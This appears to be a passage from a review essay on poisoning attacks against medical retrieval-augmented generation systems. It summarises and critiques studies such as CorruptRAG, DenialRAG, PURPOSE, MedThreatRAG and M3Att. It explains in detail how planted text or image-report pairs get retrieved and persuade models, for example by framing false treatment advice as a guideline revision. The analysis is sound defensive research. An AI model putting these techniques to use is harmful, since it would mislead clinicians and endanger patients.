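In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested that middle ground by varying how many of the query's words the attacker knew. They used 300 queries on SciFact, a collection of 5,183 PubMed abstracts, and 323 on NFCorpus, a collection of 3,633 documents on nutrition and medicine. Both collections are biomedical, but the queries are scientific claims and search topics, not questions about patients. The main system combined a keyword ranking with one from latent semantic analysis, an older way of turning texts into lists of numbers.

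With the whole query and five poisoned documents per query, at least one poisoned document reached the top ten for every SciFact query and 91% of NFCorpus queries. The five documents made up only 0.10% of SciFact and 0.14% of NFCorpus, but the attacker had written all five for the query in question.

Attackers who knew only part of the query also often succeeded. On the 162 SciFact queries with at least eight usable words, knowing two randomly chosen words, about a fifth of the total, got a poisoned document into the top ten 39.5% of the time. Knowing four words raised this to 89.5%. On NFCorpus, two words worked 84.8% of the time, but its queries average only 2.5 usable words, so two words were often the whole query. For the woman with the embolism, an attacker who guessed "embolism", "anticoagulant" and one or two other words might do nearly as well as one who knew the full question, at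 least in a corpus this small. A corpus of 2 million abstracts would contain many more genuine passages with the same words.

On SciFact, a single poisoned document per query always reached the top ten, so planting more mainly pushed out genuine evidence. Without poisoning, 66.3% of queries had at least one relevant genuine document in the top ten. That share fell to 64.7% with one poisoned document per query and 54.7% with five, so a model would still have received some genuine evidence alongside the false documents in more than half of cases.

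Sung and colleagues then planted documents for all the queries at once, so that planted documents made up 22% of SciFact and 31% of NFCorpus. Documents planted for one query turned up in the results for others. When they ranked NFCorpus by latent semantic analysis alone, an average of 7.2 of the top ten documents were poisoned, and 32.8% of queries had any relevant evidence in the top ten, down from 49.8% when they targeted one query at a time. Contamination on this scale is implausible for PubMed but less so for a small hospital collection that accepts contributions.

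The researchers repeated part of the test with BGE-small, a newer embedding model with 33 million parameters. Documents that only repeated the query reached the top ten every time on both collections. When the researchers appended an unrelated malicious instruction, the rate stayed at 100% on SciFact and fell to 98.8% on NFCorpus. This agrees with Xian and colleagues' finding that added text barely reduces retrieval. However, Xian and colleagues used retrievers released between 2020 and 2023, and BGE-small is a small model. There appears to be no published test of their attack on the larger embedding models now available.

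Sung and colleagues tried to filter out copied questions by rejecting any document that contained nearly all of the query's words. This removed every document that repeated the full query, but it also removed genuine documents. On the clean NFCorpus, ranking quality fell by half, from 0.267 to 0.134 on a scale from 0 to 1. Documents built from only four of the query's words still passed the filter for 78% of SciFact queries.

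### Poison that fails after retrieval

Neither Xian and colleagues nor Sung and colleagues tested their poisoned documents in a full pipeline with chunking and a reranker. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three earlier attacks in such a pipeline in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*. One was the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, which also places the question in front of the false text. Six language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max, answered questions from three general datasets. In this study, an attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's answer.

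The three attacks succeeded 84 to 96% of the time when the system had only a retriever and a language model, but only 12 to 37% of the time when it also used chunking and reranking. For GPT-4o on one dataset, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88% to 13%.

Chunking can separate the part of a document that resembles the question from the part that contains the false claim. The first part may then rank high but do no harm, while the second ranks too low to reach the model. Nie and colleagues measured the loss of similarity to the question by dividing the similarity of a document's best chunk by that of the whole document. With chunks of 128 characters, the median ratio was 0.30 to 0.34 for the three attacks. Chunks that reliably survived reranking had a ratio of about 0.70 or more.

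The reranker is a second obstacle because it ranks passages higher when they read coherently and answer the question. A passage tuned only to have the right embedding may do neither.

Nie and colleagues then designed an attack for the full pipeline. It includes both the topic and the false answer in each part of the document, so that each part makes sense on its own, and tunes the text to score highly with both a retriever and a reranker. The attacker needs either an open model similar to the target's reranker or a way to see a reranker's scores. The attack succeeded 89 to 96% of the time in the full pipeline, but only 70 to 77% of the time when the system embedded the whole document before splitting it into 128-character chunks.

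The attack probably needs both agreement with the reranker and coherent chunks. The success rate for GPT-4o fell from 92% to 56% without reranker agreement, and to 43% without the coherence requirement. These results do not support their claim that reranker agreement is the most important part of the design.

Chunking may protect clinical systems less than these figures suggest. Nie and colleagues used chunks of 128 to 512 characters, the smallest of which hold only about 20 words. The NICE system allowed chunks of up to 600 tokens, enough for several paragraphs. A short question followed by a few false sentences would fit into one such chunk. With 512-character chunks, the median ratio for the earlier attacks was already around 0.7, roughly the level at which chunks began to survive reranking.

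The reranker would still be an obstacle for Xian and colleagues' passages, which are irrelevant to the doctor's question. It would be a much weaker obstacle for a fluent false recommendation on anticoagulants, because that recommendation answers the question.

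## How contradictory evidence changes the model's answer

A poisoned passage can reach the model without changing its answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compares its own attack with an older one that tunes random text until it resembles the question. The retriever returned this random text for 99 to 100% of questions, but the models gave the attacker's answer only 1 to 10% of the time. To meet the generation condition, a passage has to contradict the answer the model would otherwise give, and the model has to follow the passage.

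Researchers call such a contradiction a knowledge conflict. Suppose an attacker plants a passage warning against direct oral anticoagulants for patients like the woman with the embolism. The passage conflicts with the model's training if the model has learned that doctors usually prefer these drugs. It also conflicts with the rest of the prompt if the retriever has returned a genuine guideline that recommends them. If that recommendation is newer than the model's training, the guideline may be the only evidence the model has against the false passage.

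When a retrieved passage contradicts what a model learned in training, the model often follows the passage. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) cites earlier research in which models did so when the passage was coherent and sounded authoritative. Developers want this behaviour because RAG is useful only if a model accepts facts newer than its training. The model's answer can also depend on how many passages support each possible answer, the order of the passages, how recent they appear and the assumptions in the question.

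*LLM Robustness Against Misinformation in Biomedical Question Answering* (Bondarenko and Viehweger, 2024) is an early test of how far models follow false text. It put 2,400 questions to Gemma 2, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral with no context, correct context, or false context written by a language model. Llama 3.1's accuracy was 0.65 without context, 0.80 with correct context and 0.17 with false context. Its drops from the first two conditions to the third were the largest of the four models. But the prompt told the models they could assume the context was accurate, so the test measured how well they followed instructions at least as much as how well they judged evidence. The NICE assistant's instruction to use only the supplied chunks might have a similar effect.

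### A false document on its own

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on health questions. They used two collections from TREC, a series of search system evaluations. Human assessors had judged the documents in these collections for correctness, credibility and usefulness. Helpful documents agree with the medical consensus and harmful ones contradict it. They kept only questions with at least one document of each type, which left 22 on COVID-19 treatments from the 2020 collection and 27 on general health from the 2021 collection, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. These 49 questions came with 422 helpful and 296 harmful documents.

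The researchers added adversarial documents from an earlier study that two of them had conducted with other colleagues. In that study, they used language models to generate the documents in six ways. Two methods reworded harmful documents, and one reversed the facts in helpful documents. Another two imitated harmful documents, taken either from the same question or from different ones. The last, called Liar, wrote a document from scratch to support a wrong answer.

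Six models answered each question both with one document provided and with none. Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged whether each answer agreed with the medical consensus. Its judgements closely matched those of GPT-4o-mini, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.90 on the COVID-19 questions and 0.82 on the others. Amirshahi and colleagues acknowledge that automatic judges can miss subtle errors.

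The researchers placed the documents directly in the prompt, so their results show what happens after retrieval has succeeded, not how often an attack on a complete system would work. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the consensus when the question was neutral. In each cell, the first figure is for general health and the second is for COVID-19.

| Model | No document | Helpful | Harmful | Liar |
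|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89 / 86 | 98 / 95 | 38 / 70 | 4 / 19 |
| GPT-5 | 82 / 86 | 99 / 95 | 43 / 80 | 3 / 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70 / 86 | 97 / 93 | 36 / 66 | 1 / 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63 / 86 | 93 / 93 | 34 / 62 | 1 / 23 |
| Phi-4 | 67 / 95 | 97 / 93 | 35 / 64 | 2 / 15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 82 / 91 | 94 / 91 | 38 / 58 | 0 / 19 |

One Liar document made every model answer nearly all the general health questions wrong, including many that it answered correctly without a document. The figures without a document are less precise than the others because they rest on only 27 and 22 answers per model, so one answer moves them by 4 or 5 points. This uncertainty is far too small to explain the effect of the Liar documents.

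The adversarial documents varied widely in strength. On general health questions, GPT-4.1 agreed with the consensus 61 to 63% of the time with reworded documents, about 35% with reversed facts, and 6% with imitations of harmful documents on the same question. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that Liar documents are more persuasive because their wording does not depend on an existing text, while reworded documents keep the weaknesses of their originals. But GPT-4.1 agreed with the consensus less often with the harmful originals (38%) than with the reworded versions. Rewording may have softened the false claims, but the comparison is rough because the two sets weight the questions differently.

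All six models resisted false documents better on COVID-19 than on general health. Amirshahi and colleagues think developers may have trained models more heavily against pandemic misinformation than against claims such as toothpaste curing pimples. The original documents also came from different sources, news in the 2020 collection and general web pages in the 2021 collection, but this cannot fully explain the gap, which also appears with Liar documents that the same method produced from scratch for both collections. If training on public controversies explains the gap, models may have little of this protection on specialist questions such as which anticoagulant to choose.

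### True and false documents together

Amirshahi and colleagues tested mixtures of true and false documents only on GPT-4.1. For general health questions worded in line with the consensus, 2% of the model's answers agreed with the consensus when it saw just a Liar document. Adding a helpful document raised agreement to 39% if it came before the Liar document and 45% if it came after. When the same questions were paired with the imitations of harmful documents instead, adding a helpful document raised agreement from 7% to 41% and 49%, respectively.

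Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that helpful evidence can preserve a model's robustness, but in these pairs it gave only partial protection. GPT-4.1 agreed with the consensus on 92.5% of the same questions when it had no documents, and much less often when it had one genuine and one fabricated document.

Helpful documents protected the model much better when they outnumbered the false ones. With eight helpful passages and two false ones, GPT-4.1 agreed with the consensus on every general health question that was neutral or worded in line with it. With eight Liar passages and two helpful ones, it agreed on only 4% of the questions worded in line with the consensus. The larger group always came first, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the number of passages from the effect of their order. The experiment was also small, since the published percentages for the ten-passage tests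 match fractions of 23 general health questions and 16 COVID-19 questions. One different answer would change a percentage by about 4 points for general health or 6 for COVID-19.

In another test, a reranker chose the ten passages for each question from the full collection, which was about 78% adversarial, with six adversarial documents for every helpful one. On average, more than nine of the ten passages were adversarial, and agreement on neutral questions fell to 13% for general health and 25% for COVID-19. Amirshahi and colleagues see this as evidence that retrieval is the main weakness of RAG, but the reranker was choosing from a mostly adversarial collection, and a hospital's corpus would have to be very badly contaminated to resemble it.

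The evidence on whether document order matters is mixed. Amirshahi and colleagues report that it made little difference, although results were 6 to 8 points better when the helpful document came second in each of the three comparisons they describe. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a University of Waterloo thesis that examines whether models reason about evidence or mainly follow its stance, reports a clearer effect. The first of its two studies has the same design as Amirshahi and colleagues' work, so its similar results do not independently confirm theirs. In the second, five models checked claims from Check-COVID, a scientific dataset, and Emergent, a dataset of rumours that journalists had investigated. The models often reversed their verdict when the evidence took the opposite stance, and the order of the documents affected their answers.

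A careful person who knew nothing about a claim would also change their verdict if given the opposite evidence, so the reversals alone do not show that models fail to weigh evidence. The effect of order is better evidence of such a failure, because swapping two documents adds no information about which is true.

### When the question takes a side

The wording of a question can also favour one answer. Amirshahi and colleagues asked each question in a neutral form, one that assumed the correct answer, and one that assumed the wrong answer. In the last two, the user either cited a doctor who endorsed the treatment or expressed disbelief that it worked. Without any document, GPT-4.1's agreement on general health questions was 93% when the question assumed the correct answer, 89% when it was neutral and 67% when it assumed the wrong answer.

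The researchers report the same ranking across models and datasets, but their figures contain exceptions. With a helpful document on COVID-19, GPT-5 agreed with the consensus 86% of the time when the question assumed the correct answer and 96% when it assumed the wrong one. The question's wording mattered much less than a strong false document. With Liar documents on general health, no model agreed with the consensus more than 13% of the time, however the question was worded.

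*Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, from the Radiological Society of North America, reports a study that found larger effects of wording on answers to radiology questions. Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues gave ten models 200 text questions and 200 questions with images. They added a confident expert-like statement, a hint that the more sophisticated answer was better, or a misleading fact. The expert-like statement reduced average accuracy from 84.8% to 63.7% on text questions and from 59.5% to 14.6% on questions with images.

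Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 25%. The models scored lower than that on images, which suggests that many followed the misleading text towards a particular wrong answer. Warning them about misleading cues raised accuracy on these questions by only 15.8 points, and showing them an example of the error raised it by 24.9. The misleading text was in the question itself, and models may give less weight to similar wording in a retrieved passage. But a doctor who already suspects the wrong diagnosis could make an attacker's false passage more persuasive.

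### How one passage can outweigh several

One false passage can override several correct ones if it explains why they contradict it. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* introduces CorruptRAG, an attack that presents the correct answer as outdated and the false answer as the latest finding. With one planted text per question, it succeeded 84 to 98% of the time on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. A single text from the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, which only supports the false answer, succeeded 52 to 83% of the time.

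In a test with GPT-4o-mini on one dataset, adding more texts with the correct answer cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but cut the success rate of CorruptRAG's main version only from 97% to 80%. Adding correct passages therefore works much better against a bare false claim than against a claim that the correct passages are out of date.

Suppose four passages recommend one drug and a fifth states that the recommendation has since changed. Older sources would disagree with the fifth passage if the change were real, so a model that accepts it no longer counts the other four against it. This reasoning is often sound. For example, doctors should follow the 2026 embolism guideline even if four older documents contradict it. The attack works because the model cannot tell a real revision from an invented one by reading the text.

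Zhurekbay and colleagues designed a more direct attack, DenialRAG, which uses one passage of at most 100 words. The passage names the correct answer, explains why earlier sources supposedly got it wrong and gives the false answer instead. In tests on four models, leaving the correct answer unnamed reduced the attack's success by 7 to 12 points, depending on the dataset. Removing the denial altogether reduced success by 17 points on average.

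The planted passage also remained effective among genuine ones. With 19 clean passages beside it, DenialRAG still succeeded 93% of the time on Mistral-7B and 83% on Llama 3.1 8B. Changing its position among five passages altered the success rate by at most 4 percentage points. But probably far fewer than 19 of the clean passages stated the correct answer, since in a sample of 50 questions from the CorruptRAG study, most had fewer than three relevant passages among the first five. For the same reason, voting across passages may not help, because it works only if enough of them support the right answer.

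An attacker can also avoid contradicting the genuine passages. *PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that keeps the established facts and adds an invented later event that changes the answer. For example, to make a model name the wrong chief executive of Apple, the attacker would acknowledge that Tim Cook had held the post and invent a recent handover. M3Att, an attack on pairs of images and reports, instead uses clinically ambiguous wording.

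Wang and colleagues designed the PURPOSE attack for systems that check retrieved passages against each other or against the model's own knowledge. They tested it on 45 combinations of five models, three checking methods and three datasets. PURPOSE had the highest success rate in 35 combinations and averaged 9.7 points more than the best earlier attack in the comparison. The comparison left out CorruptRAG, which also presents the false answer as an update, so it does not show how much inventing an event adds to PURPOSE's success rate. Wang and colleagues also counted an answer as a success if it treated both the true and the false claim as plausible.

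Their results suggest that a believable update matters more than citing authorities. Adding named authorities to the passage raised the attack's success rate on one dataset by only 1 to 8 points, depending on the system. In Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests, AuthChain, an attack built on fabricated citations, succeeded 74% of the time on smaller or cheaper models and 49% of the time on more advanced ones.

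None of these three attacks was tested on clinical questions. All three studies used the same general datasets, with questions such as how many episodes a television series has. Wang and colleagues leave medicine to future work. Models may know standard treatments better than such details, and so be harder to mislead about them. But medical recommendations change, so an invented revision may seem more believable in medicine than in many other subjects.

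### Whether stronger models correct false evidence

Amirshahi and colleagues' tests only partly support the idea that the problem should shrink as models learn more medicine and notice more contradictions. When a Liar document concerned COVID-19, GPT-5, the newest model tested, agreed with the consensus 31% of the time, compared with 19% for GPT-4.1. On general health, GPT-5 did slightly worse, at 3% compared with 4%.

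Zhurekbay and colleagues compared four smaller or cheaper models with GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash. All five attacks worked less well on the second group, but their average success rates were still 43 to 65%. DenialRAG's success rate fell the most, from 84% to 53%, while CorruptRAG's fell only from 77% to 65%. They suggest that a stronger model can use its training to reject a flat denial of something it knows, but cannot easily rule out that the fact has changed since training.

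Their results for individual models fit this explanation. On GPT-5.5, the newest model they tested, DenialRAG succeeded 31 to 44% of the time and CorruptRAG 69 to 91%. CorruptRAG succeeded only 36 to 57% of the time on the older GPT-4o, so GPT-5.5 was not safer in every respect.

The exact rates call for some caution. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted any response that contained the false answer as a success, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. The CorruptRAG researchers had reported success rates of 85 to 89% for the same version of their attack on GPT-4o. The gap between the two studies is larger than many of the differences between models, so the choice of questions or the test procedure may affect the rate as much as the model does.

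Models resist false passages better when the system makes them consult their own knowledge. AstuteRAG, one of the methods Wang and colleagues tested, has the model write down what it already knows and reconcile it with the retrieved passages. With GPT-5.2, the PURPOSE attack succeeded 59 to 84% of the time in an ordinary RAG system but only 8 to 23% with AstuteRAG. The same method protected DeepSeek-V3.2 much less, with success rates of 51 to 72%. A capable model may have the knowledge to reject a false passage but not use it unless prompted to.

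### What a sceptical model would lose

A model that relies more on its training than on the documents will also reject true documents that contain new information. For the woman with the embolism, it might disregard both a forged warning about her anticoagulant and the 2026 guideline.

Amirshahi and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of this cost. Let *H* be a model's accuracy with a helpful document, *L* its accuracy with a Liar document and *B* its accuracy with no document. If a share *p* of prompts contain the Liar document and the rest contain the helpful one, a model that uses its documents has an average accuracy of

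(1 − *p*) × *H* + *p* × *L*

Ignoring the documents gives *B* instead. The two are equal when

*p* = (*H* − *B*) / (*H* − *L*)

For neutral questions on general health, this gives a break-even share of about 10% for GPT-4.1, 18% for GPT-5, 28% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 32% for the DeepSeek model. GPT-4.1 would be more accurate with documents than without them unless more than about one prompt in ten contained a Liar document. These estimates assume one document per prompt and count all errors equally, although a dangerous dose is much worse than a needlessly cautious answer.

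The case for using documents is even stronger when the answer is new. The TREC questions date from 2020 and 2021, so the models' training data probably included many of the answers, which raises *B*. For a recommendation that changed after training, *B* could be close to zero, and a model that ignored its documents would almost always be wrong. The model would also lack the knowledge to recognise a forgery.

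An overall rate of poisoning can also hide a targeted attack. A planted passage about one anticoagulant might raise *p* close to 1 for questions about that drug and leave it at zero for all others. The hospital would then have good reason to use its documents in general, but its model would still give dangerous answers about that drug.

Wang and colleagues' results show why tests on familiar facts are not enough to judge a sceptical system. Without an attack, AstuteRAG, which has the model consult its own knowledge, raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on two of the three datasets, from 77% to 89% and from 88% to 94%, and lowered it on the third, from 85% to 78%. Consulting its own knowledge therefore did little harm overall to the model's accuracy on questions whose answers it could have learned in training. None of these experiments gave models genuine and forged guideline revisions side by side and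 measured how often they accepted each.

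## Poisoned pairs of images and reports

A poisoned text passage has to meet the retrieval and generation conditions with the same words. When each corpus entry pairs an image with a report, an attacker can use the image to get the entry retrieved and the report to supply the false finding.

If a hospital's assistant ranks stored X-rays only by their similarity to a new one, an attacker can write anything in a stored report without affecting the entry's rank. For example, the attacker could attach a report of clear lungs to an unaltered X-ray of pneumonia. For the next patient with a similar pneumonia, the false entry would rank exactly as high as the entry with the correct report would have.

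Some systems compare the new X-ray with the stored reports instead. The attacker then needs a false report whose embedding stays close to X-rays of the disease. That may not be difficult, because medical image encoders often confuse a finding with its absence, as CheXagent did with pleural effusion.

The model also receives the patient's own X-ray, so it could in principle detect that a retrieved report does not match it. But a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering, because the retrieved report describes a different patient, and patients with similar images often differ in some findings.

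### MedThreatRAG's three attacks

Zuo and colleagues built a set of attacks called MedThreatRAG. The attacker cannot read the corpus but can add image-report pairs to it through its regular updates. The system under attack retrieves pairs with CLIP or an open version of it. CLIP is an OpenAI encoder that places images and text in the same embedding space. A vision-language model then reranks the pairs, and the best ones go to the model that answers.

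In a text attack, the attacker pairs an image with a false report, typically one that reverses a finding. An attacker without access to the retriever has a language model such as GPT-4 write a plausible but wrong report. If the attacker has access, they use an algorithm to adjust the text so that the wrong answer is more likely.

In the image attack, an image generator trained on chest X-rays produces a synthetic X-ray from a written description. An algorithm then changes the X-ray to raise its total similarity to a set of clinical questions, so that one image might appear in the results for many of them.

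**Cross-modal conflict.** The attacker changes both halves of the pair to raise a combined score:

λ₁ × cos(image, report) + λ₂ × log P(wrong answer)

The first term rewards a pair whose image and report have similar embeddings, which helps the pair pass as a genuine entry. The second rewards a pair that makes the model more likely to answer wrongly. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two terms. A pair can score well on both because embeddings capture what a report is about better than whether it is true.

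Zuo and colleagues tested LLaVA-Med-1.5, an open medical vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and Qwen-VL, a general model from Alibaba. Both models are more than two years old. The table gives F1 scores as percentages. Each share is the proportion of poison, and "mixed" means text and image poisoning combined.

| Condition | LLaVA-Med-1.5, IU-Xray | LLaVA-Med-1.5, MIMIC-CXR | Qwen-VL, IU-Xray | Qwen-VL, MIMIC-CXR |
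|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 58.00 | 88.37 | 53.63 | 75.54 |
| Clean retrieval | 79.02 | 91.45 | 72.46 | 85.98 |
| Text, 15% | 60.40 | 92.62 | 66.80 | 80.36 |
| Image, 15% | 71.12 | 85.84 | 68.75 | 81.84 |
| Mixed, 15% | 59.26 | 80.99 | 65.24 | 78.25 |
| Text, 35% | 53.73 | 86.28 | 60.42 | 72.34 |
| Image, 35% | 67.17 | 84.22 | 64.14 | 76.54 |
| Mixed, 35% | 51.36 | 74.93 | 57.35 | 68.19 |

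On IU-Xray, clean retrieval raised LLaVA-Med-1.5's F1 by 21 points, and 15% text poisoning removed nearly 19 of them. With 35% mixed poisoning, the model did worse than with no retrieval. The paper's headline reduction of 27.66% is a drop in percentage points, from 79.02 to 51.36, which is a loss of 35% relative to the original score.

Poisoning text did more damage than poisoning the same share of images in six of the eight comparisons. One would expect this if the report contains the false finding and the image mainly helps the pair rank high in retrieval.

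### When poisoned retrieval is worse than none

In the MedThreatRAG results, retrieval from a poisoned corpus gave a lower F1 than no retrieval in 9 of the 24 poisoned conditions, two at 15% poisoning and seven at 35%. Accuracy was lower than without retrieval in six conditions, all at 35%.

For LLaVA-Med-1.5 on IU-Xray, a straight line between the two mixed results crosses the no-retrieval score at about 18% poisoning. This estimate rests on only two points, but it suggests that retrieval would still help on average with a small amount of poisoning.

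The margin depends on how much clean retrieval helped. On MIMIC-CXR, it added only 3 points to LLaVA-Med-1.5's F1, and five of the six attacks pushed F1 below the no-retrieval figure. On IU-Xray, clean retrieval added 19 points to Qwen-VL's F1, which stayed above the no-retrieval figure under every attack.

### Problems with the MedThreatRAG figures

Poisoning 35% of a corpus the size of MIMIC-CXR would mean poisoning about 80,000 studies, and even 15% would mean about 34,000. Zuo and colleagues conclude that a single planted entry can steer the output, but none of their reported experiments used only one.

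They also describe cross-modal conflict as their most damaging attack, but the results have no separate row for it. If "mixed" means that some poisoned entries have false reports and others have synthetic images, the experiment does not show that a contradiction within a pair does any extra harm.

The paper's prose misreports several of its results. It gives LLaVA-Med-1.5's F1 under 35% mixed poisoning as 47.08, but the table lists that figure as precision and gives F1 as 51.36. For the image attack, it gives 59.10, which is the recall from the text attack. It also calls 58.00 the clean score, although that is the score without retrieval. These errors affect Zuo and colleagues' argument that Qwen-VL did worst in every attack because it lacks medical training. On IU-Xray under 35% mixed poisoning, Qwen-VL beat LLaVA-Med-1.5 by 57.35 to 51.36.

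There is a more serious fault in Zuo and colleagues' ablation, a test that isolates one part of a system at a time. They applied 15% mixed poisoning separately to the retriever, the reranker and the generator, and concluded that the generator was the most vulnerable. Anyone can recompute F1 from precision and recall.

| Poisoned part | IU-Xray, published | IU-Xray, recomputed | MIMIC-CXR, published | MIMIC-CXR, recomputed |
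|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 56.61 | 57.04 | 86.42 | 87.68 |
| Reranker | 57.37 | 57.20 | 86.26 | 86.05 |
| Generator | 55.15 | 57.48 | 85.18 | 86.21 |

On the recomputed figures, poisoning the generator did the least damage on IU-Xray, and the reranker was marginally the weakest part on MIMIC-CXR. The differences are small. But accuracy falls furthest with the generator, by a point or two on IU-Xray and less on MIMIC-CXR, so the conclusion has some support. It is unclear, though, how an attacker who can only add entries to a corpus would poison the generator alone.

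In the main results, the F1 values do match the precision and recall, but there are other oddities. For LLaVA-Med-1.5 on IU-Xray, recall divided by precision rounds to 1.20 in all eight conditions. With yes/no questions, that ratio equals the number of positive answers the model gave divided by the number it should have given. The attacks would have had to change which questions got a positive answer without changing how many did, which is very unlikely to happen eight times.

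On MIMIC-CXR, 15% text poisoning slightly raised the same model's F1 but lowered its accuracy from 89.81% to 81.79%. That accuracy means about 18% of answers were wrong, which is inconsistent with the published precision of 93.07% and recall of 92.17%. With those values, the model could have got at most about 15% of yes/no questions wrong.

False reports could plausibly mislead these models, and the experiments on text also suggest this. The exact figures deserve little weight until someone repeats the work.

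### An attack that does not need the question

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, study a harder problem, in which the attacker does not know what users will ask and poisoned entries make up less than 1% of the corpus. Their attack, M3Att, targets systems that compare the new image with stored images.

Chest X-rays look much alike, so their embeddings are close together. Any new X-ray will have many genuine images near it, and a handful of poisoned ones would seldom rank first by chance. But the embeddings also form clusters, probably because there are only so many common views and disease patterns. New X-rays tend to fall in the same clusters, so an attacker can target them.

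To attack retrieval, the attacker first collects a sample of images similar to those in the corpus, sorts their embeddings into clusters and averages the most central ones in each cluster. The attacker then picks a real image whose embedding is already near one of these averages. Finally, an algorithm makes small changes to the image's pixels to move its embedding even closer, under a cap intended to keep the changes invisible.

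A little geometry shows why the middle of a cluster is a good place to be. Let each genuine image have an embedding *μ* + *d*, where *μ* is the centre and *d* is the image's own deviation, with an average squared length of *s*². If the deviations are independent, then on average:

squared distance between two genuine images = 2*s*²

squared distance from a genuine image to the centre = *s*²

An image at the centre is therefore closer to a new X-ray than a typical genuine image is. It will not always rank first, because a large corpus may contain a genuine image that is even closer.

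In a test on IU-Xray with CLIP, Yang and colleagues planted only 40 poisoned entries, one for each cluster. A poisoned entry ranked first for 32.56% of questions, in the top three for 60.69% and in the top five for 75.87%. In one example, altering a single image raised the share of test questions for which it ranked in the top five from about 0.01% to 5%. Most of the corpus filters they tried made little difference.

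### False findings within the range of clinical doubt

The other half of M3Att is the rewritten report. Yang and colleagues argue that a model with medical training will reject a blatant error, such as a disease that does not fit the image, so their attack exploits questions on which doctors themselves might disagree. They had GPT-5 rewrite the reports in three ways:

- Severity: the disease stays the same, but the report makes it milder or more serious, or turns a normal finding into a suspicious one.
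- Diagnosis: the report names a different disease that looks similar on the image and is about as common, such as pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) in place of viral pneumonia.
- Urgency: the report plays down a finding or lengthens the time to follow-up, or does the reverse and raises a possible cancer.

If a corpus contained CT reports, an attacker might rewrite one to describe another patient's embolism as old and not in need of urgent treatment. An assistant that retrieved this report for the woman in the emergency department might understate her risk. But Yang and colleagues tested only chest X-rays and tissue slides, and left CT and MRI to future work.

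Not every rewrite is as subtle as the theory requires. One of the two printed examples changes a normal chest X-ray report into one that describes mild abnormalities of the heart, lungs and bones. The patient's doctor could check these false findings against the image.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether people could spot the rewritten reports by having two doctoral candidates in medicine look for them among 200 medical texts. The candidates' average F1 was 0.49 when 10% of the texts were poisoned and 0.09 when 1% were. Most of the drop is probably due to poisoned texts being rarer, though the researchers take the lower score as a sign of how well the changes blend in. A reader who caught half the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged 6% of the genuine ones would score 0.49 at 10% and 0.13 at 1%. The test covered only the texts, so it doesn't show that a radiologist would overlook the changes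 to the images.

### What M3Att did to five models

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and LLaVA-Med. The models answered yes/no and multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, wrote radiology reports and classified tissue slides. Each model received only the top-ranked entry. A panel of three other language models judged the written reports, and its scores agreed well with those of two medically trained volunteers on a sample of 100.

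For questions and classification, the main results use accuracy rescaled for guessing. If *s* is the plain accuracy and *r* is what guessing would achieve:

scaled accuracy = max(0, (*s* − *r*) / (1 − *r*))

The scaled score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. On a yes/no question *r* is 0.5, so 10 scaled points correspond to 5 points of plain accuracy. GPT-4o's scaled score on yes/no questions from IU-Xray fell from 89.64% to 77.88% under attack with CLIP, a fall in plain accuracy from about 95% to 89%.

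The table gives the plain average of the eleven published scores for each model. The attacked column also averages over two retrievers, CLIP and BGE-VL.

| Model | No retrieval | Clean retrieval | Under attack | Only where the poison came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 65% | 54% | 31% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 53% | 72% | 63% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 57% | 50% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 57% | 47% | 22% |
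| LLaVA-Med | 16% | 39% | 31% | 15% |

Yang and colleagues report an average loss of 8.78%, presumably meaning points, since the plain average of the losses in their main results is 9.1 points. GPT-4o lost the most, at 11 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the least, at 7. Medical training did not obviously help or hurt, since LLaVA-Med and GPT-5 Chat both lost about 9 points.

The chest X-ray tasks lost an average of 7.4 points, compared with 13.6 for the slide classification tasks. A slide's label is a single category, so a model that copies the wrong category from the retrieved entry gets the whole answer wrong. A chest X-ray report can be wrong about severity and still support the right answer to many questions.

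All five models still did better with the attacked corpus than with no retrieval. This differs from the worst MedThreatRAG results mainly because M3Att's poison reached the model in fewer than half of cases.

The last column, which Yang and colleagues label "filtered", covers only the questions for which the system retrieved the poison. On these questions, every model's average was at or below its no-retrieval figure. The comparison is rough because the filtered questions may have been harder or easier than the rest. The column measures how well the attack meets the generation condition, not the damage to the system as a whole.

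The two conditions together roughly account for the overall loss. On yes/no questions from IU-Xray, GPT-4o scored 89.64% with clean retrieval and 61.50% when the poison came first, a drop of 28 points. If the poison comes first for a third of questions, the expected loss is about 9 points, compared with an actual loss of 12 points with CLIP.

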